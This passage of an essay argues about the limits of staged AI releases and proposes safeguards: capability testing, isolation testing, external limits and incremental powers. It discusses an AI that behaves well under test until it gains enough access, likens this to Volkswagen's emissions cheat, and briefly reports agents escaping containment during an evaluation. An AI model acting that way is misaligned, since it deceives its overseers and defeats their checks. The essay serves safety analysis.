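All these rules assume that a small trial limits the damage. This is true if the system behaves in the trial as it will later, and if the harm appears soon enough for someone to notice, grows with the number of users, and stops when the operator withdraws the system. The harm from a wrongful stop or a bad recommendation usually fits this description, unlike harm that is sudden, irreversible or able to spread beyond the trial.

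Suppose each use of an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that harms people far outside the pilot. A pilot with 10,000 uses would have a 99% chance of missing this fault. After a full release with a million uses a day, the first disaster would happen in about a day on average. In the 1% of cases where the pilot reveals the fault, it does so by causing the disaster. Smaller steps would not help, because a single use can cause the disaster.

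Van de Poel's conditions work poorly in such cases once the trial has begun. He asks for compensation where harm can't be reversed, but nobody can compensate a person who has died. His condition that developers first use every other reasonable way to learn about the risks is more useful here.

The problem is worse if a system behaves differently when someone tests it. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. Measurements on real roads exposed the difference, so live testing can catch a system that changes its behaviour only when it recognises an artificial test. It would not catch an AI system that behaves well until it has enough access to do otherwise. Suppose a developer puts the chance of this at one in ten. Both a safe system and one waiting for more access would pass every small stage,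 so after ten successful stages the chance is still one in ten.

Even isolation, the obvious precaution, can fail. In 2026 OpenAI failed to contain the agents it was testing in an evaluation.

The best reply to this objection is that, before a public trial, the developer needs other good evidence that the system can't cause the irreversible harm or that some barrier would prevent it. Experts can try to bring out dangerous abilities, including by retraining the model. Outside testers can try to break the system's isolation. Engineers can add physical or software limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation. None of this is conclusive, and the results may not hold for a more capable model, so the developer has to repeat the work for each one.

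A developer can also widen a system's powers separately from its number of users. An agent might first read files, then propose changes, and then make changes that a person can undo. It could take irreversible actions only after the developer had separate evidence that this was safe. In the meantime, the developer could learn about ordinary value conflicts. The EU's requirement that decisions in a test be reversible follows the same reasoning.

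The objection is therefore a reason to do more before a staged release, not to skip the stages, since releasing the same system to everyone at once would be no safer. But if a developer has no good evidence that the system won't cause catastrophic harm, even a pilot with ten users is too large.
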